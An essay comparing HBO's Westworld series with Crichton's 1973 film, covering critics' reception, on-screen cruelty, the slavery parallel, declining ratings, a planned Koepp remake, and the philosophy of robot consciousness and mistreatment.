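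For two seasons, the series is about emancipation, as the hosts try to escape. After that, Nolan and Joy are more interested in control, whoever has it. The hosts' moral complaint still holds when they take control, because keeping someone in a loop for entertainment is no better when a host does it. The discovery that people have loops too weakens the complaint more. Jaynes held that bicameral people deserved neither credit nor blame for their actions. If William spent thirty years in a loop of his own, it is harder for Dolores to hold him responsible for what he did to her.

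In the last episode of the series, nearly everyone on Earth, human or host, is dead or doomed. Dolores survives in the Sublime, where she rebuilds Westworld for one final test. HBO cancelled the series before Nolan and Joy could show the result.

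## What reviewers and scholars made of the change

According to the academic journal boundary 2, reviewers of the series' early episodes expected another robot uprising and were already tired of the idea. By the first-season finale in December 2016, critics were crediting Nolan and Joy with a fresh approach to Crichton's material. Ten years after the premiere, HBO had dropped the series from its streaming service, and Warner Bros. was planning to remake the film.

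### Better than the film

Critics who preferred the series thought it had more to say. Empire called the film "a bit of fun cinematic escapism" that Nolan and Joy had turned into a complex narrative, and likened the series to Ron Moore's remake of the space series *Battlestar Galactica*. David Barr Kirtley, who watched the film only after seeing the new episodes, went further, calling the series "a vast, vast improvement" on a podcast panel transcribed in Lightspeed's *Media Review* (2016). He described the film's plot as basically "evil robots go crazy and try to kill people" and found the film slow and its two human leads uninteresting, though he admired Yul Brynner and the portrayal of the park.

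Much of the added depth comes from the change of viewpoint. According to SF Encyclopedia, the series shows the guests from outside, as though a Martian archaeologist were studying them. Walton (2026), in *HBO's Remake of a Classic Sci-Fi Film Turns 10*, describes the hosts' violence as "a synthetic revolution instead of a senseless slaughter". The hosts needed a grievance to revolt rather than simply malfunction, so Nolan and Joy had to give them memories and attachments that Crichton's robots could do without.

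James Hughes defended the film in *Where Nothing Can Go Wrong*, published in The Paris Review just before the series began, arguing that viewers already feel for Crichton's machines. The Gunslinger's death in the saloon is messy, and its boots scuff the floorboards as the body is taken out. A conveyor belt carries the dead to what Hughes calls a kind of robot ER, where technicians carefully rewire them. He thinks the crude, handmade circuitry under the skin adds to the sympathy. Omni reads the film more broadly, finding in it both the technological awe of the space race and the distrust of institutions that came with Watergate.

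Kirtley's summary is unfair to the robots, since nothing in the film shows that they are evil, and the summary leaves out the staff. His view of the characters is better supported. Although Hughes can pity a body on a conveyor belt, the body has no dialogue.

The New Atlantis noted after the first season that the revolt might seem to fit an old cliché of monster stories, in which people learn that their creation has a mind when it tries to kill them. Nolan told Empire that robots in films are usually destroyers, and that his series had "a little bit of that" but was more interested in the grey area. Maeve is his best evidence, because her most independent act is getting off a train, but Dolores fits the cliché rather well, which is a weakness of the series.

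### The cruelty on screen

Other critics suspected that HBO was selling the cruelty that the series condemns. The Paris Review recalled that press reports on the trailers had focused on the graphic sex, and that the actors' union had issued warnings about some of the scenes. The New York Times' *'Westworld' Is a Provocative but Flawed Sci-Fi Shoot-'Em-Up* (2016) observed that the guests' fantasies almost all involve murder, rape or torture. When a colleague raises this in the fourth episode, Ford replies that the founders wrote a hundred hopeful storylines and that almost nobody wanted them. The reviewer thought Ford could be a cable network's head of drama. HBO could use the same excuse as Delos and blame its customers.

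Sam Briger put a friendlier version of the point to Nolan on NPR's Fresh Air. He mentioned the rape implied but not shown in the first episode, and asked whether Nolan and Joy meant to criticise the entertainment industry's use of sexual violence to attract viewers. Nolan said they did. He said they were using the series to ask why people enjoy such things in films, television and novels, partly because the hosts would begin to ask the same question: "what is wrong with us?"

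Why people enjoy watching cruelty is a good question, but raising it does not settle the complaint. A series can raise the question while supplying cruelty for viewers to enjoy, and those who are enjoying it need not stop to answer. Nolan's defence works better when a scene makes the cruelty harder to enjoy, as the first episode does by leaving the rape off screen and staying with Dolores's story afterwards.

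The New Republic found more than titillation in the brothel scenes. It said prostitutes are as prominent in *Westworld* as in HBO's *Game of Thrones*, but the harm the work does to them is much more central to the story. The customer gets his pleasure because the woman sets aside her own desires and becomes "a kind of living puppet". Joy described a similar aim in WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, a May 2018 interview. She said she wanted to examine the habit of sorting women into saints and sinners, and that she and Nolan had finished the second season's scripts before the #MeToo movement began.

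In *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?*, a New York Times opinion piece, the psychologist Paul Bloom and the neuroscientist Sam Harris (2018) called the series "a powerful work of philosophy". They thought the suffering had to be on screen. People in a seminar can argue about whether it would matter if robots were conscious, they wrote, but someone who watches Evan Rachel Wood and Thandie Newton in torment already knows the answer from gut feeling. Gut feeling is a poor guide to whether a host has a mind, given how easily the editors switched it off. Bloom and Harris also rely on it for what viewers think of a guest who tortures something that begs like a person, and it is a better guide to that.

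The Lightspeed panel saw a different problem in the park's rules. Nolan and Joy had explained the guests' behaviour by comparing the park to video games, but the panellists played those games and found them stricter than the park. In *Skyrim*, guards recognise a murderer who comes back to town and demand payment of a bounty. In *Red Dead Redemption*, a posse of marshals goes after the killer, and eventually the army does. A guest at Westworld can shoot everyone in the saloon and pay the same daily fee as a guest who came for an adventure. John Joseph Adams suggested that the park should fine people for killings outside the storylines. Rajan Khanna thought the lack of any penalty made the place even darker.

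The guests look monstrous partly because Nolan and Joy designed a park that never punishes them, which most game designers would not do. That choice affects what the series can show about human nature.

Crichton also invited his audience to enjoy themselves first. The presenter in the film's opening commercial addresses the cinema audience, as though selling them the vacation. Busk points out that no character is watching the commercial.

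### Slavery and race

The hosts' revolt reminded several writers of American slavery. Gregory Hampton, a literature scholar at Howard University who has written a book on slaves and robots in fiction, told Pacific Standard in *Can 'Westworld' Give Us New Ways of Talking About Slavery?* that science fiction has long used aliens to stand for marginalised people, and that the device can reach an audience that "maybe doesn't want to deal with race up front." The article notes that the series hardly addresses race directly, so viewers who would rather not think about it need not do so.

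*Westworld as the Internal Enemy* (2016) compares the park's staff with slaveholders who feared a revolt. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that freed slaves could never join white society, partly because of "ten thousand recollections, by the blacks, of the injuries they have sustained". The parallel is close, except that Delos can erase its hosts' memories, and the trouble starts when Ford's update brings some of them back.

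Ford's role undermines the comparison with slavery. Splice Today objects that the man who kept the slaves turns out to have organised their rebellion, and that without him they "wouldn't even know they were slaves." The review calls this "a white savior narrative with a vengeance". Enslaved Americans did not need an owner to make them aware of their enslavement, and a story in which the hosts do need one flatters the owner. Maeve's return to the park weakens the objection a little, if Nolan is right that nobody programmed it. Mead and Applebaum, who read the film as a story of racial oppression in 1975, did not face this difficulty, because nobody at Delos sets Crichton's robots free.

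### The shrinking audience

*Westworld* was a hit for HBO at first. According to Paste's *Westworld Debut Earns HBO's Biggest Premiere in Years*, the first episode drew 3.3 million viewers across two broadcasts and streaming, compared with 764,000 for *Vinyl*, HBO's other expensive launch of 2016. That December, HBO's programming president, Casey Bloys, was counting on *Westworld* for "many seasons to come".

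Boyle (2026) reports in *10 Years Ago Today* that the ratings fell slightly in the second season and then halved with each later season. The fourth season had less than a quarter of the first season's viewers, and HBO cancelled the series one season short of its planned five. The series had won nine Emmy Awards from 54 nominations, according to TheWrap's *'Westworld' Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp*.

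Some critics think the series strayed too far from Crichton. SlashFilm's *Westworld Movie Remake In The Works After HBO's Cancellation* says Nolan and Joy dismayed some viewers by leaving behind the "robots-killing-humans baseline." Inverse's *Old Town Road* ranks the series among HBO's best science fiction, but says that it never fully captured the feel of the film and that a new version could update the story "without bewildering the audience."

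The ratings do not show that viewers were tired of the hosts' grievances. The hosts were the sympathetic leads from the start, and the season that told their story most simply was the most popular. Boyle blames a convoluted plot, and TheWrap also found the later seasons increasingly hard to follow. Walton praises how the first season's mysteries came together and thinks the series never managed it again. The waits between seasons were also long, and KQED was already complaining in 2018 about the 16 months between the first two and the year and a half or more before the third. The third season then left the park for the outside world. Any of these could have driven people away, and the ratings do not show which did.

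Some viewers liked the difficulty. In *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, a review in a science fiction research journal, Faucheux (2021) defends both seasons but admits needing two rewatches to appreciate their "genius". Faucheux's partner vowed never to watch the series again, and Faucheux guesses that their two reactions were typical of fans.

Some reviewers also criticize the film's pace. Kirtley said he barely made it through. Even Kenneth Lowe, who admires the film, concedes in Paste's *Westworld Saw Machines Supersede Humanity 50 Years Ago* that some scenes run too long. Lowe thinks it becomes a true horror film only when the Gunslinger kills John and comes after Peter. People probably miss that chase in the series, where it is seldom so clear who is after whom.

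### A remake of the film

In May 2026, the trade press reported that Warner Bros. was developing a new *Westworld* film written by David Koepp, who adapted Crichton's *Jurassic Park* for Steven Spielberg. Film Stories' *Westworld remake in the offing; David Koepp writing the script* quotes the trade site Deadline as saying that Koepp is "going straight back to Crichton's original film". Film Stories took this to mean a lean thriller rather than another meditation on artificial life.

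Reports conflict about the director. Deadline wrote that a "major filmmaker" was circling the project, and SlashFilm reported speculation that it might be Spielberg. TheWrap said no director was circling. Particle.news' *Warner Bros. Developing New Westworld Film With David Koepp Writing* says that Variety also found no director attached, and that Koepp told Polygon Spielberg was not involved. The industry database Production List, in an entry last updated on 9 June, listed the film as in early development, with no director formally attached.

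In late August the Chinese site Sina Entertainment reported in *《西部世界》宣布拍新电影 大卫·凯普编剧* (2026) that talks with a major director were under way, but it cited only foreign media and may have been repeating the news from May. Warner Bros. has not released a plot, so it is too early to tell whether Koepp's robots will act out of grievance or simply malfunction.

### Which version is closer to real AI

The film turned fifty in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in an anniversary essay Lowe reads it as a warning about this kind of AI. He opens with the supervisor's speech from the first staff meeting and asks what happens when people build a thing they hardly understand and then "give it the run of the place". He thinks the technology in Crichton's stories usually works and the people operating it are the weak point. On this reading, the film is more realistic than the series,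 because its machines can be dangerous without becoming conscious, as long as people depend on them and don't know how they work.

Lowe's examples have aged badly because AI has become far more capable since he wrote. He compared the robots' poorly made hands to those in AI-generated pictures, and dismissed generative AI's output as useless and shoddy. But his main argument has become stronger, because people hand more work to machines that do it well, whether or not they understand the machines.

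The film does not settle whether the robots are conscious. Lowe calls them "soulless machines", while another anniversary essay, in The Conversation, calls the Gunslinger "sentient". The answer does not affect Crichton's warning, since John is killed whether or not the robots are conscious. It would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to treat the Gunslinger, but the film offers little help with that decision. Lowe admits that it leaves the ethics to the viewer.

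When WBUR asked whether AI would develop as it does in the series, Nolan answered, "No, not at all," and called *Westworld* "a flight of fancy, and a parable". He was more worried about Facebook feeds than about robots that look like Thandie Newton. Joy thought an intelligence without a body could do more damage than one with a body, because people would trust it with their data. She also called the series a cautionary tale about hubris, the mistake of thinking that "if we created it, we'll always be able to control it." Bigliardi found almost the same mistake in the control room of Crichton's film.

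Bloom and Harris take the series' question more literally. They argue that if consciousness comes from processing information in a complex enough way, it need not depend on flesh, and people may one day build conscious machines. Harming such a machine would be wrong to the degree that it could suffer. Nobody has a reliable test for this, and Bloom and Harris are certain that machines will seem conscious long before anyone knows whether they are. They also question using such machines as servants. Designing a robot to enjoy drudgery would not obviously make this right, any more than breeding humans to be willing slaves would make slavery right.

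Bloom and Harris's second argument applies if the robots feel nothing. They say that cruelty to lifelike robots hardens people towards one another, as Kant thought cruelty to animals did. BMJ's *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (2020) questions this kind of reasoning, because it is not clear what makes an act wrong if it harms nobody, infringes no rights and causes no offence. A guest could argue that murder is wrong because it has a victim, which a pretend murder lacks.

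The guest's reply is a serious problem for the second argument. Bloom and Harris concede that the evidence linking violent video games to real violence is weak. They answer that harming a host would feel identical to harming a person, but this is a guess about a place that does not exist. The reply weakens their first argument much less, because the guest has to know that Dolores feels nothing before he can say there is no victim, and he is relying on the company's word for that.

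The philosopher of consciousness David Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, that the bicameral mind, which the series draws on, is "hopeless as a theory", even for robots. He said it would be much easier to program them to monitor their own thoughts. But he also wondered whether anything as complex and brain-like as a host would be so easy to control.

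The institute's article adds that robots which learn from how people treat them could learn the wrong lessons from abuse. The guests' cruelty could then get people killed even if the robots were never conscious.
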